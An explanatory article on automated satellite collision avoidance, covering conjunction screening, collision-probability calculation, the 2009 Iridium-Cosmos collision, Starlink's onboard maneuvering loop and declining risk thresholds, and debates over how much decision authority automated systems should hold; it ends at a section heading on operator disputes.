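# Automated Collision Avoidance in Satellite Megaconstellations: A Case Study in Delegation

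## From collision warning to maneuver: the steps and who can take them

A megaconstellation is a fleet of hundreds to thousands of satellites that one operator, a company or agency, runs as a single system. Most megaconstellations fly in low Earth orbit, below about 2,000 km, which they share with other satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments from past collisions and explosions. A satellite with thrusters can move to avoid a collision. For most of the history of spaceflight, people decided each time whether it should. Some operators have now automated that decision because their fleets have more close approaches than an on-call team could handle. Most of the systems in use appear to apply fixed rules and numerical optimization, so "automated" is a safer term for them than "AI".

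According to the German Aerospace Center (DLR) page *Collision avoidance*, surveillance networks had cataloged more than 40,000 objects in orbit by April 2026, most of them larger than 10 cm. More than 18,000 active satellites were flying among them, over 12,000 of these in low Earth orbit. Another million or so pieces larger than 1 cm are largely untracked, and avoidance systems cannot steer satellites around objects that have not been detected.

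### Speed and uncertainty

Objects in low Earth orbit travel at 7 to 8 km per second. They approach each other at about 11 km per second when their orbits cross at a right angle, and at about 15 when they meet head-on. Even at 11 km per second, they cover the last kilometer in under a tenth of a second, which is too little time to steer away on sight. Avoiding a collision therefore depends on predicting a conjunction, or close approach, hours or days ahead.

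The predictions are never exact. An operator usually knows its own satellite's orbit well, but for debris it relies on radars and telescopes that observe each object only occasionally. According to NASA's handbook of best practices (2026), most sensors in the US military's network are also used for other work, and weather, viewing geometry and equipment outages can all prevent them from tracking an object on request. Between sightings, software extrapolates the object's path. The thin upper atmosphere slows each object by an amount that depends on solar activity and the object's shape, and sunlight also pushes on it. A small error in the estimated drag becomes an error in when the object will reach a given point, so the uncertainty grows each day, mostly along the direction of flight. Analysts record this uncertainty in a covariance, a matrix that gives the size and direction of the likely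 errors in position and velocity.

### The collision of 2009

On February 10, 2009, Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, collided over Siberia at nearly a right angle with Cosmos 2251, a Russian one that had been out of service for more than a decade. It was the first known collision between two satellites. By late August the US tracking network had cataloged 1,366 pieces of debris, and more than half of the Iridium 33 pieces were in orbits likely to last a century.

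Kelso's *Analysis of the Iridium 33-Cosmos 2251 Collision* found that SOCRATES, a free public conjunction service, had listed the pair in all 14 reports it issued in the week before the collision. But nobody could have identified the fatal pass from those reports. The predicted miss distance was 117 m in one report and 1.2 km a day later. In the last report before the impact it was 584 m, which put the pair 152nd on that day's list. The Iridium fleet alone had more than a thousand predicted passes within 5 km that week. SOCRATES used two-line elements, the coarse orbital data that the US government publishes, which come without a covariance.

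Better data existed in two separate places. The US military kept a precise catalog that it did not release. Secure World Foundation (2012), a space policy organization, notes that the American and Russian militaries both tracked the two satellites accurately and had screening procedures, but neither screened this pair. Iridium knew its satellite's planned maneuvers. Roughly nine hours before the collision, Iridium 33 fired a thruster twice in a routine correction that raised its orbit by 8.3 m. Over the following hours, that small change shifted the satellite a few hundred meters along its track.

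Iridium's flight dynamics staff later replayed the event with archived data from the company and the military. Shepperd's *Subsequent Assessment of the Collision between Iridium 33 and COSMOS 2251* reports that the military's data alone gave an estimated chance of collision of practically zero on the eve of the impact. Combining Iridium's orbit estimate and planned burns with the military's data on Cosmos raised the estimate to between one in a thousand and three in a hundred, depending on how the analysts modeled Iridium's uncertainty. The analysis was done in hindsight, but the difference is very large, and the methods needed to calculate the probability already existed in 2009.

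The remedy was mostly a matter of policy. By April of that year, Iridium and the military had outlined an arrangement that is still broadly in place. The operator submits its planned trajectories, and the military compares them with its catalog and returns the close approaches. This comparison, called screening, began as a service for the Space Shuttle after the Challenger accident of 1986, and after 2009 the military extended it to every working satellite. USSPACECOM's *Space-Track.org Demonstration*, a walk-through of the website where US Space Command shares its results, reports an average of 650,000 warnings a day for more than 10,000 active spacecraft. The service is free, but Space Command only supplies data and cannot tell an operator what to do.

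### One warning, handled by a team

Suppose an agency's Earth-observing satellite and an old fragment are due to cross paths in a week. The agency's flight dynamics staff have already submitted an ephemeris, a table of the satellite's predicted positions and velocities that includes any planned maneuvers. NASA recommends that the ephemeris cover the next seven days, and that operators update it three times a day for satellites that dip below 500 km, where drag is strong.

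Every eight hours the military's software moves an imaginary ellipsoid along the protected satellite's predicted path and lists every object that enters it. For Iridium the ellipsoid now measures 2 by 25 by 25 km, large enough that most of the listed objects will pass harmlessly. For each object the software posts a conjunction data message (CDM), a standard warning that gives the time of closest approach and the predicted state and covariance at that time of both the protected satellite and the other object, called the secondary.

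The military's part ends there, and the operator, or someone working for it, has to judge the risk. At the European Space Agency (ESA), software collects each CDM and computes the probability of collision, or Pc, the estimated chance that the two objects will hit each other, once with the orbit in the message and once with ESA's own estimate of where its satellite will be. If the result exceeds a set level, the software also drafts a maneuver. *ESA's Collision Avoidance System at ESOC*, by Schaus, Weber and colleagues, describes the next steps for the agency's Sentinel satellites. An automatic alert goes to a dedicated on-call phone. If the analyst escalates the case, a script opens a ticket, and those involved later write up what they learned.

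Much of the analyst's work is deciding whether the data are reliable. If trackers have not observed the fragment recently, the prediction of its position may span a longer period than the observations it is based on, and NASA generally treats such data as unfit to act on. More tracking may help. New CDMs arrive through the week, the covariance shrinks as the encounter approaches, and most alarms cease to be a concern.

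Waiting therefore saves maneuvers, but it makes the remaining ones larger. The team must decide by the maneuver commitment point, the last moment that leaves time to plan, upload and perform the maneuver. The usual maneuver is a short push with or against the direction of flight, half an orbit before the encounter, because this changes the orbit's height most on the opposite side of the Earth. At an altitude of 550 km, a speed change of 1 cm per second moves the satellite nearly 40 m up or down half an orbit later. The same push made a day before the encounter shifts the satellite about 2.6 km along its track.

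NASA advises operators to cut the Pc to about a thirtieth of the level that triggered the maneuver, since its studies found little benefit in reducing it further. The new path must also not create another collision risk, so the planners send an ephemeris that includes the burn for screening and wait for the result. If the secondary is a working satellite that can move, they also have to contact its operator and agree on which satellite will move.

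The next step is to decide whether to maneuver. *Conjunction Assessment Requirements for NASA Spacecraft* (Newman, 2026) describes two decision points in NASA's process, one to begin planning a maneuver and one to carry it out. The satellite's mission team makes the maneuver decision, with advice from an analysis group at the Goddard Space Flight Center. In the same briefing, Newman warns that the "automated system still requires manual analysis".

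Operators sometimes have to rush through these steps. Space Daily's *Anatomy of a debris incident* describes how controllers of ESA's Swarm-B satellite had 39 hours before a piece of debris flew by, and only two radio contacts in which to send commands. Lost operating time and staffing are often a greater burden than the fuel. ESA (2021) reports that in one case a fifteen-second burn interrupted a satellite's work for eight hours, and the agency must also keep experts available around the clock.

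### The probability of collision

Miss distance alone is a poor guide to collision risk. A predicted miss of 200 m is comfortable if trackers know both positions to within 10 m, but worrying if they know them only to within 100 m. Researchers supporting the Shuttle program had worked out the usual remedy by 1992. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019) explain the reasoning in prose in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*.

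A fast encounter is over so quickly that the analyst can treat both paths as straight lines and the covariance as constant. The objects then sweep past each other along their relative velocity, and only their sideways offset decides whether they touch. That reduces the problem to two dimensions, in the plane perpendicular to the relative velocity, called the encounter plane. The analyst adds the two covariances together and projects the sum, C, onto this plane. The sizes of the two objects combine into one circle, whose radius R is the sum of the radii of spheres drawn around each of them. A collision happens if the true offset falls inside the circle, so Pc is the share of the probability that lies there:

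Pc = 1/(2π√det C) · ∬ exp[−½ (r − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − m)] dx dy, taken over the circle x² + y² ≤ R²

Here r = (x, y) is a possible true offset and m is the predicted one, whose length is the miss distance d. If the uncertainty has the same standard deviation σ in both directions, and R is small beside σ, the probability density hardly varies across the circle. The integral is then close to the circle's area, πR², times the density at distance d:

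Pc ≈ R²/(2σ²) · exp(−d²/(2σ²))

The first factor shrinks as the uncertainty spreads out. The second shrinks as the uncertainty tightens around a miss. Take a combined radius of 10 m and a predicted miss of 200 m, and change only the quality of the tracking:

| Uncertainty σ | R²/(2σ²) | exp(−d²/(2σ²)) | Pc | Against a threshold of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.98 | about 5 × 10⁻⁵ | below |
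| 100 m | 5 × 10⁻³ | 0.14 | about 7 × 10⁻⁴ | above |
| 30 m | 6 × 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10⁻¹¹ | far below |

At 30 m the approximation is inaccurate, and the full integral gives a value nearly twice as large, but the conclusion is the same. For this pass, Pc peaks at about 9 × 10⁻⁴, when σ is d/√2, or 141 m. It stays above one in ten thousand for any σ between roughly 65 and 690 m, so a 200 m miss warrants a maneuver only when σ is in that range.

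The top and bottom rows both lead to "no action", for opposite reasons. With σ at 30 m, the trackers know the objects will miss. With σ at 1,000 m, they know so little that any particular outcome, including a hit, is improbable. Specialists say the probability has been diluted. Hejduk and colleagues compare this to two cars somewhere in a large parking lot. The cars are probably not side by side, but only because few pairs of cars are, and a better look might find them touching. In a typical event, the probability is diluted a week ahead, rises as the data improve and then falls. The commitment point can arrive before the probability falls, or even before it rises.

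Researchers disagree about what an operator should do when Pc is low but diluted. Some hold that dilution all but disqualifies Pc as a measure of danger, and more cautious methods exist. ESA's software, for example, can search for the covariance that gives the highest Pc. Hejduk and colleagues would treat a diluted Pc like any other. Maneuvers carry risks, such as a stuck thruster or lost observations, so they think the evidence has to justify moving, and that moving because of uncertainty alone would add considerable work. This is a defensible policy for a service with limited staff, but it means that a satellite may hold its course near an object because poor tracking has lowered the Pc.

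Understating the uncertainty in orbit data can also hide a real collision risk. In Iridium's replay, the company's raw orbit estimate three days before the collision gave a Pc of about 10⁻¹¹, the same as the bottom row of the table. Iridium knew that its software of that era understated its errors several days out. Shepperd substituted a wider covariance, with a standard deviation of 20 m vertically and sideways and of 60 m plus 120 m per day along the track. This raised the Pc to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which, unlike the original figure, would have prompted a maneuver.

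Careful analysts can therefore calculate different probabilities of collision (Pc) for the same close approach. Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, expects NASA and the Department of Defense to get different values without either being wrong, because they work from different data. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, caution that Pc values added up over many events may not match the long-run frequency of collisions, so a Pc of 10⁻⁴ does not necessarily mean that one in ten thousand such passes will end in a collision.

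### Where the threshold comes from

The maneuver threshold is the probability of collision (Pc) above which an operator moves its satellite. Most operators use 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand. NASA recommends this value because it has historically balanced safety against disruption to missions, and suggests 10⁻⁵ for operators who want more caution. SpaceX uses a far lower threshold for its Starlink fleet. A lower threshold means more maneuvers. No physical law determines which value to use. NASA specialists Hejduk and colleagues write, "The choosing of a risk exposure posture is a human decision." They compare this to how governments set safety rules for cars, where more protection is always available at more cost.

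Analysts who share a threshold can still make different decisions, as a small experiment shows. In *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, Ravi, Frueh and colleagues gave the same 30 conjunctions to six analysts at five agencies and companies and asked whether they would maneuver in each case. One analyst chose to maneuver 17 times, another only once, and the other four 5, 9, 11 and 14 times. One pair of analysts agreed on only 37% of the events.

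Part of the spread arose because one of the five organizations uses a threshold of 10⁻³ and the rest use 10⁻⁴. The remainder came from judgment. Some analysts chose to maneuver when the Pc jumped suddenly, others wanted a stable trend before committing, and a few considered the fuel a maneuver would use. The researchers deliberately picked and adjusted events that sat near the threshold, so analysts surely agree more often in everyday work. Still, an engineer automating these decisions has to choose which analyst's judgment to follow.

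### Six tasks to hand over

Delegation here means letting a system make and carry out a decision without asking a person each time. Collision avoidance includes at least six tasks that an operator might delegate, and the operator can delegate some and keep the rest.

| Task | The question | Who answers it in a conventional operation |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | What will pass close by? | Military screening software |
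| Assessing | Is the risk high enough, and are the data good enough, to act? | Software computes Pc, an analyst judges |
| Choosing a maneuver | When should the satellite burn, in which direction and for how long? | Software proposes, engineers select |
| Executing | Does the burn go ahead? | The mission team approves and sends the commands |
| Settling which party moves | If both satellites can maneuver, which one does? | The two operators, case by case |
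| Setting the threshold | At what Pc does a satellite move? | The operator's management |

Computers have long handled detection and most of the arithmetic in the next two tasks. At many organizations, people still make the final decision on whether to maneuver, because a wrong decision can lead to the loss of a satellite. DLR names SpaceX as a company whose satellites maneuver automatically when a threshold is crossed. Whoever sets that threshold in effect decides thousands of cases in advance.

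An operator can delegate five of these tasks on its own authority, but not the decision about which party moves, because that decision also binds the other party. If the other object is a dead satellite or a fragment, the question does not arise, and if it is a working satellite without propulsion, the answer is obvious. The decision is hard when both satellites can maneuver. Each operator may plan a sensible burn around the other's published path, and the two burns together may put the satellites on a collision course. A larger screening volume does not solve this, because a CDM includes only what the other operator had disclosed when the screening software ran.

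One party therefore has to take maneuver responsibility, the duty to move while the other holds its course. *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper by Hejduk, Miller and colleagues from NASA, SpaceX and elsewhere, found coordination between operators almost wholly unregulated. There were no standard risk levels and no machine-to-machine protocol for exchanging decisions, and operators did not even have to register a contact address. In 2026, NASA still advises operators to contact each other and agree case by case, though it doubts that this will scale as fleets grow.

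### What is left for people

People can keep very different amounts of control over an automated system. In the agency workflow, a person approves each maneuver, and the satellite doesn't move if nobody can be reached. In a looser arrangement, the system acts by default and a person can intervene. NASA asks that every automated system at least let operators on the ground pause or abort a planned maneuver, and be able to suspend its own avoidance temporarily so that another operator can move. In the loosest arrangement, people choose the threshold and the rules, read the statistics and perhaps revise the settings, but no one reviews individual maneuvers before they happen.

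The authority to intervene is useful only if the person who holds it has enough time and information to act. Iridium's older satellites needed about 15 minutes for planning and upload, and they accepted no changes in the last 6 minutes before a burn, so a controller who learned of a danger 20 minutes ahead could not respond in time. Someone who supervises thousands of satellites and hears of a maneuver after it has happened cannot intervene either.

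The word "autonomous" blurs these distinctions, because in the industry it usually means that the satellite computes its maneuvers on board. The computer's location doesn't determine who makes the decisions. Iridium 33 calculated its own thruster pulses on that last morning, but people had specified how large a change to make and at which point in its orbit. A computer in a ground station, meanwhile, can plan and command a burn without anyone's approval. Hejduk and colleagues add that if a satellite and its ground station are in almost constant contact, it hardly matters which does the calculation, since they can share new data within moments. They judge a system by whether it can quickly obtain the data it needs and quickly tell other operators what it has decided.

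By that test, the bottleneck is often outside the satellite. Military screening runs every eight hours, and a file that just misses one run waits for the next, so NASA estimates that an operator may need up to 16 hours to have a planned path checked. Even if a satellite can replan in minutes, its operator must still announce the maneuver that far ahead for operators of nearby satellites to learn of it in time.

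## Starlink: a fleet that moves without asking a person

Starlink is the satellite internet network of the American company SpaceX, which launched the first batch of satellites in May 2019. *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) reports that the network had more than 11,000 satellites by October 2026, and describes a system that plans avoidance maneuvers with no human in the loop and takes responsibility for maneuvering by default. The fleet made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 31, 2026, or one every 76 seconds on average. Some press reports now call the company SpaceXAI, but it called itself SpaceX in its July 2026 report to its American regulator.

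### The control loop

In a 2023 paper, Hejduk and colleagues describe how SpaceX got around the eight-hour wait between military screenings. The company has the military screen a deliberately large volume around each satellite's path. The screening returns CDMs for many objects that will pass at a harmless distance, and together these messages form a snapshot of the catalog near the satellite. With this snapshot on board, the software can immediately test any new path against the surrounding traffic, even a path it worked out after the screening.

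The satellite also has somewhere to be. While it climbs from its injection orbit, and again when it descends at the end of its life, it follows a master trajectory that SpaceX uploads. In its working orbit it has to stay inside a small box, which fixes its place relative to the rest of the fleet. SpaceX has tightened these boxes over the years, so small corrections are frequent, often daily. The loop combines both aims:

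1. About every ten minutes, the software recomputes the satellite's position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours.
2. If that path would leave the box or stray too far from the master trajectory, the software plans one or more burns to correct it.
3. It checks the resulting path against the objects in the uploaded CDMs.
4. If any conjunction is too risky, it alters the path and checks again, until it finds one that stays below the threshold.
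5. The satellite sends the accepted plan down at the next reasonable opportunity, and a ground system turns it into an ephemeris for other operators.

The trajectory planner can still change any burn more than 12 hours ahead. Inside 12 hours (3 hours during ascent or descent), the software locks the plan, and only its collision avoidance part can make changes. A satellite in its working orbit typically burns within about five hours of the plan becoming final, and a climbing or descending one within about an hour. Military screenings are more than five hours apart, so a burn can be over before any screening has taken it into account. Some burns also create a new conjunction beyond the 12 hours the avoidance software considers, and SpaceX accepts that the satellite will then have to move again.

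Hejduk and colleagues judge this scheme adequate against debris if the threshold is cautious, because debris usually follows a predictable enough path. It is weaker against working satellites because the snapshot contains only the plans their operators had already shared. To address this, NASA and SpaceX agreed that SpaceX would make every avoidance maneuver between the two fleets, while NASA would publish its planned burns at least 24 hours ahead and keep to them. Hejduk and colleagues report that the arrangement works.

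The loop that Hejduk and colleagues describe repeatedly searches for a path that meets a fixed limit, which does not require machine learning, though Pultarova (2024), in *SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months*, wrote that the satellites make these decisions "using onboard AI".

### One burn, and how much notice it gave

SpaceX now shares its satellites' planned paths more often. Starlink's instructions to other operators describe three uploads a day to the military's Space-Track website, each covering 72 hours. Starlink's *Trajectories*, a documentation page for SpaceX's own coordination service, describes uploads for every satellite about every 60 minutes, each covering seven days. The automated avoidance system's settings date from 2023, and SpaceX may have changed those as well.

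The documentation includes a sample file from May 6, 2026, for a satellite called STARLINK-37547, with one planned burn whose stated purpose is collision avoidance. The burn lasts 990 seconds, with an acceleration of 3.02 × 10⁻⁷ km/s² in the direction of flight. That is about 30 millionths of the gravity at the Earth's surface. The change in speed is the acceleration times the duration:

Δv = 3.02 × 10⁻⁴ m/s² × 990 s ≈ 0.30 m/s

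The satellite was flying about 330 km up at 7.7 km per second, so the burn changed its speed by roughly one part in 26,000. The effect accumulates, however. A forward push raises the orbit, and a higher orbit takes longer to complete. Each 91-minute lap becomes about 0.64 seconds longer, and on every lap the satellite falls nearly 5 km further behind its old schedule. The lag after a time t is about 3 · Δv · t, which for 12 hours gives

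3 × 0.30 m/s × 43,200 s ≈ 39 km

if drag and later burns are left aside. The height changes far less, by about 1 km at most. A satellite that may end up 39 km from its screened position needs information about objects well away from its original path, which is why the screening volume has to be so large. Other operators have the reverse problem. Pultarova cites a study by the Commercial Space Operations Center, an American tracking company, which found that a maneuver spoils forecasts of a satellite's path for several days and that the satellite may be up to 40 km from where they put it.

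The burn in the sample file began at 18:37:21 UTC, but SpaceX's system created the file at 18:42:23, five minutes into the burn. An earlier upload may well have announced the same burn, and one sample in a manual is weak evidence of routine practice. But uploads are hourly, and a climbing satellite's plan may become final only an hour before it burns, so other operators can get very little notice.

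### What people still do

People at SpaceX design the master trajectories and the boxes, choose the threshold, and decide which satellites to retire. In day-to-day avoidance, their visible role is talking to other operators. Starlink staffs an operations phone around the clock, and an email to its "High Urgency" address pages an on-call collision avoidance operator.

These conversations are much rarer than maneuvers. SpaceX (2026) reports in its July 1 filing that it coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the previous six months, or less than once for every 200 maneuvers. In most of these cases, the Starlink satellite moved. If SpaceX cannot find or reach the other operator, it takes responsibility and moves its own satellite.

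Satellites that climb or descend through Starlink's altitudes get a different arrangement, which SpaceX calls time-domain deconfliction. The passing satellite's operator is responsible for moving while the encounter is still far off, and Starlink is responsible close to the time of closest approach. If the other operator's maneuver fails, or only partly reduces the risk, Starlink can still act. The operators don't have to contact each other about each event, because each knows in advance when it is responsible. But the arrangement makes it hard to count how often the other operator moved for Starlink's benefit. Outside such agreements, SpaceX says other operators did so fewer than 20 times in the half-year.

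That number has hardly changed as the fleet has grown. SpaceX (2022) counted about ten cases between December 2021 and May 2022 in which another operator preferred to move and asked it to hold still. There were about five in the next six months. Starlink's default is easy for other operators to work with because they can usually leave the maneuver to SpaceX. But it depends on those operators holding still while Starlink moves, and on no other fleet in the area having a similar default.

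### How the threshold fell

SpaceX reports its maneuvers twice a year to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses the fleet. In mid-2021, Space Intel Report gave the company's maneuver threshold as 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵), ten times stricter than the usual 10⁻⁴. The threshold was still 10⁻⁵ at the end of 2022, when SpaceX (2022) added "even more conservative triggers" that it did not specify. Pultarova reported a cut to 10⁻⁶ in July 2024, and Kratos, a satellite technology company, gives the same value for the rest of that year. In *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, de Selding reported another cut in mid-2025. The July 2026 filing gives a threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷, along with criteria based on miss distance.

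The exact dates of these changes are uncertain. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit*, finds signs of an intermediate value near 5 × 10⁻⁶ and notes that an FCC order of January 2026 still mentions 10⁻⁶. By March 2026, however, the study *Starlink Constellation* (2026) gave 3 × 10⁻⁷ as SpaceX's reported threshold. SpaceX most likely adopted 3 × 10⁻⁷ with the cut of early 2025.

The table combines SpaceX's filings, Turyshev's compilation and press reports. It has a gap in the second half of 2021.

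| Half-year | Maneuvers | Per satellite per year, as reported or reconstructed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020–May 2021 | 2,219 | – | 10⁻⁵ |
| Dec 2021–May 2022 | 6,873 | – | 10⁻⁵ |
| Jun–Nov 2022 | 13,612 | 12 | 10⁻⁵ and stricter triggers |
| Dec 2022–May 2023 | 25,299 | about 12 | 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Jun–Nov 2023 | 24,410 | about 12 | 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Dec 2023–May 2024 | 49,384 | 27 | 10⁻⁶ |
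| Jun–Nov 2024 | 50,666 | 35 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Dec 2024–May 2025 | 144,404 | 37 to 44 | probably 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Jun–Nov 2025 | 148,696 | 36 | probably 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Dec 2025–May 2026 | 207,152 | 36 (Gen 1), 46 (Gen 2) | 3 × 10⁻⁷ and miss distance |

### Reading the counts

The half-yearly total has grown more than ninetyfold in five years. It would be a mistake to conclude that orbit has become ninety times as dangerous. Turyshev breaks the count down roughly as

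M ≈ N · Δt · Λ

where N is the number of active satellites, Δt the length of the period, and Λ the rate at which one satellite meets conjunctions that its operator acts on. Λ depends on how crowded the orbit is, but also on how well trackers know the objects' positions and on the threshold. If SpaceX lowers the threshold, M rises even if nothing in orbit has changed.

Hugh Lewis, a British professor of astronautics, told Pultarova that if SpaceX had not cut the threshold to 10⁻⁶, the fleet would have made about 25,000 maneuvers between December 2023 and May 2024, about half the actual number. By that estimate, SpaceX's decision accounts for the whole apparent doubling. Lewis had expected the larger fleet to make more maneuvers, and suspected that strong solar activity had offset the increase by dragging debris down.

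The near-tripling in early 2025 is harder to interpret because the figures for 2024 are inconsistent. Kratos reports 50,666 maneuvers in the second half of that year, at an average of 35 per satellite per year. Together these imply a fleet of about 2,900, but about 7,000 Starlink satellites were in orbit. The total may have covered only one of the two generations of satellites, which SpaceX operates under separate licenses. If so, part of the jump to 144,404 comes from counting more satellites.

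The most recent figures are more consistent. The total number of maneuvers rose by 39% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. SpaceX's averages imply that the fleet grew by just under a fifth and that each satellite moved nearly a fifth more often. Second-generation satellites account for most of the growth in maneuvers since early 2025. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives 59,414 maneuvers for Gen 1 and 84,990 for Gen 2 in the six months to May 2025. A year later, the figures were 65,137 and 142,015.

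Even if the threshold stayed the same, the fleet's own movements would complicate the comparison. The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) allows SpaceX up to 15,000 Gen 2 satellites and lets it lower those at 525–535 km to 475–485 km. According to Wall's *SpaceX Plans Starlink Orbital Changes*, SpaceX plans to lower about 4,400 satellites during 2026. These satellites will pass through other traffic on the way down and fly near different objects once they arrive.

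Outsiders can partly check the counts because the satellites' orbits are public. *Starlink Constellation* searched five shells for movements and looked for a conjunction report on the same satellite within a day of each one. By this test, 74.6% of the movements were for collision avoidance, about 197 a day. A match in time does not prove why a satellite moved, and the search may miss very small corrections. Still, the result suggests that much of the fleet's maneuvering is to avoid other objects.

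The July 2026 filing also lists the ten objects that Starlink satellites avoided most often. All ten are satellites, and together they account for only 6.5% of the maneuvers. Tiantie Keji, which SpaceX attributes to the Chinese operators GUOX and ZJ Lab, is first with 1,809 maneuvers, or ten a day. The list also includes two more satellites with the same attribution and four from the Earth-imaging company Satellogic, which together account for 5,192 maneuvers. In 2022 SpaceX named debris from Cosmos 1408, a satellite that Russia had destroyed in a weapon test, as its main concern. That debris caused over 1,700 of the 6,873 maneuvers in one half-year. The 2022 and 2026 figures are not directly comparable, since the 2026 list counts single objects and a debris cloud is spread over hundreds of catalog entries.

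### Why a large fleet needs a low threshold

An operator with a few satellites may see one or two serious conjunctions a year. If it ignores everything below 10⁻⁴, its exposure is small. A fleet with hundreds of thousands of events has to think about their sum. The expected number of collisions is the sum of the individual probabilities, so it cannot exceed the number of events times the highest probability that the operator leaves alone. For 200,000 events, roughly Starlink's half-yearly count:

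- at 10⁻⁴, up to 200,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 20 expected collisions
- at 3 × 10⁻⁷, up to 200,000 × 3 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.06

These figures are illustrative upper bounds. Most of the events that exceed 3 × 10⁻⁷ are surely far below 10⁻⁴, so a Starlink fleet run on the usual threshold would not lose 20 satellites every six months. Summed Pc values also may not match the true collision rate. But the bound shows why a company with this many satellites cannot simply adopt the threshold used by an agency with a dozen.

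Even with a low threshold, the risks left after each maneuver add up. Lewis, interviewed again in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), expects Starlink to pass a million total maneuvers as early as June 2027. He assumes that each one leaves a risk of about one in a million, which would mean one expected collision. SpaceX's present threshold is lower, at 3 × 10⁻⁷. If that much risk remained after each maneuver, a million maneuvers would mean 0.3 expected collisions, or fewer if the satellites move far enough to cut the risk well below the threshold. That is still too much to dismiss, and SpaceX has applied to fly 100,000 satellites.

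A low threshold leads to a great many unnecessary maneuvers. In the earlier example of a pass with a predicted miss of 200 m and a combined radius of 10 m, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ triggers a maneuver only if the uncertainty σ is between about 65 and 690 m. At 3 × 10⁻⁷, the range runs from about 42 m to nearly 13 km. Almost all of the added range is at the upper end, where the object's position is very uncertain and the diluted probability is below the old threshold but above the new one. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that satellites are often "dodging ghosts", because drag makes predictions so inaccurate.

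The threshold can also be expressed as a distance. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) estimates that if nothing maneuvered, some Starlink satellite would pass within 1 km of another cataloged object every 66 seconds according to its simulation, or every 47 seconds by a simpler calculation. In the second half of 2025, Starlink maneuvered about every 106 seconds. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) combines these figures. Since the number of passes grows with the square of the distance, the maneuver rate is equivalent to moving a satellite for every pass closer than about 665 to 788 m. The software uses risk rather than distance, so it will ignore some closer passes and react to some wider ones.

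### Probability and permission

*A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026), an essay in the online magazine The Space Review, starts from SpaceX's July filing. Oktenli calls Starlink's policy deliberately conservative and does not think its satellites move too often, but he objects to treating an estimate as an order. At ESA, several teams typically start preparing a maneuver when Pc exceeds 10⁻⁴, and they may still decide against it. When software fires the thrusters because Pc has crossed a threshold, people have already made that final decision months or years earlier, when they wrote the code and chose the settings.

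He therefore wants operators to keep three layers apart:

- The evidence layer estimates where the objects may be and how uncertain that is.
- The decision layer compares options, including their timing, their cost to the mission and the risk that remains.
- The authority layer determines which kinds of maneuver the system may start, under what conditions, and who can veto, widen or end that permission.

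In Starlink's case, the CDM snapshot belongs to the evidence layer and the search for an acceptable path belongs to the decision layer. The threshold belongs to both upper layers because it sets how much risk is acceptable and also permits the satellite to act. When SpaceX lowered the threshold from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, it made the fleet more cautious about collisions and also permitted the satellites to move in many more situations.

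Oktenli's main proposal, which he calls authority contraction, is that a system's freedom to act should shrink when its data are old, the covariance is poor, models give conflicting results, nobody knows whether the other object can maneuver, or contact with its operator fails. The system could still request new observations, prepare options, or carry out the safest response that people had approved for such conditions. It should not gain freedom just because time is running out.

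### The cost of waiting

A person could not safely pause the whole fleet's maneuvers for long. *An Orbital House of Cards* estimates that if every satellite in orbit lost the ability to maneuver or control its orientation, there would be a 17% chance that two cataloged objects would pass close enough to risk a collision in the next 24 hours, and a 15% chance of such an approach involving a Starlink satellite. These figures depend on the study's assumptions about satellite size. By the same arithmetic, the risk during a one-hour pause would be under 1%.

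Human review of each maneuver would also be possible. At ten minutes each, the 207,152 maneuvers would take about 34,500 hours to review in half a year, or eight people on duty around the clock. SpaceX could afford that. An hour's review would often fit into the five hours before a satellite in its working orbit fires its thruster, but not into the single hour that a climbing satellite may have. It is less clear what the reviewers would contribute. Almost every alarm at such low probabilities is false, and the analysts Ravi and colleagues tested often disagreed even about cases near a familiar threshold. Reviewers who see a harmless event every few minutes would probably approve whatever the software proposes.

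Oktenli accepts much of this. He thinks that requiring a person to approve every small correction could itself be dangerous, and he would authorize minor, reversible adjustments in advance. He would require stronger evidence, coordination or a new human decision for larger deviations, maneuvers near protected regions and cases where the other party's intentions are unclear. It is hard to say which maneuvers are minor. The sample burn changed the satellite's speed by only 0.3 m/s, but could have put it 39 km from its expected position half a day later. A sensible limit would have to consider the displacement and whether other operators know about it, as well as the change in speed.

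Authority contraction is harder to reconcile with how Starlink works. The loop already narrows authority in one respect, since the trajectory planner can no longer change the plan inside 12 hours. But the collision avoidance software can still change it until the end, and with a threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷, poor tracking often makes the satellite more likely to move. This is defensible against debris, because a fragment cannot react, the software checks the new path first, and a needless burn uses only a little fuel and slightly reduces service. Moving early may well be the safest response people would approve in advance for such a case.

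Oktenli has a stronger case when the other object is a working satellite with unknown plans, because the two may move into each other's path. SpaceX reports receiving ephemerides from other operators that put satellites on physically impossible paths or greatly understate the uncertainty, and a Pc computed from such data means little. But these encounters also leave the least time to act. Starlink argues that one late avoidance might have failed if it had needed human approval. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what a satellite should do when its data are bad and time is short. SpaceX can decide that for its own fleet, but another operator controls whether the other satellite holds its course.

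## Two disputes over who should move: Aeolus in 2019 and OneWeb in 2021

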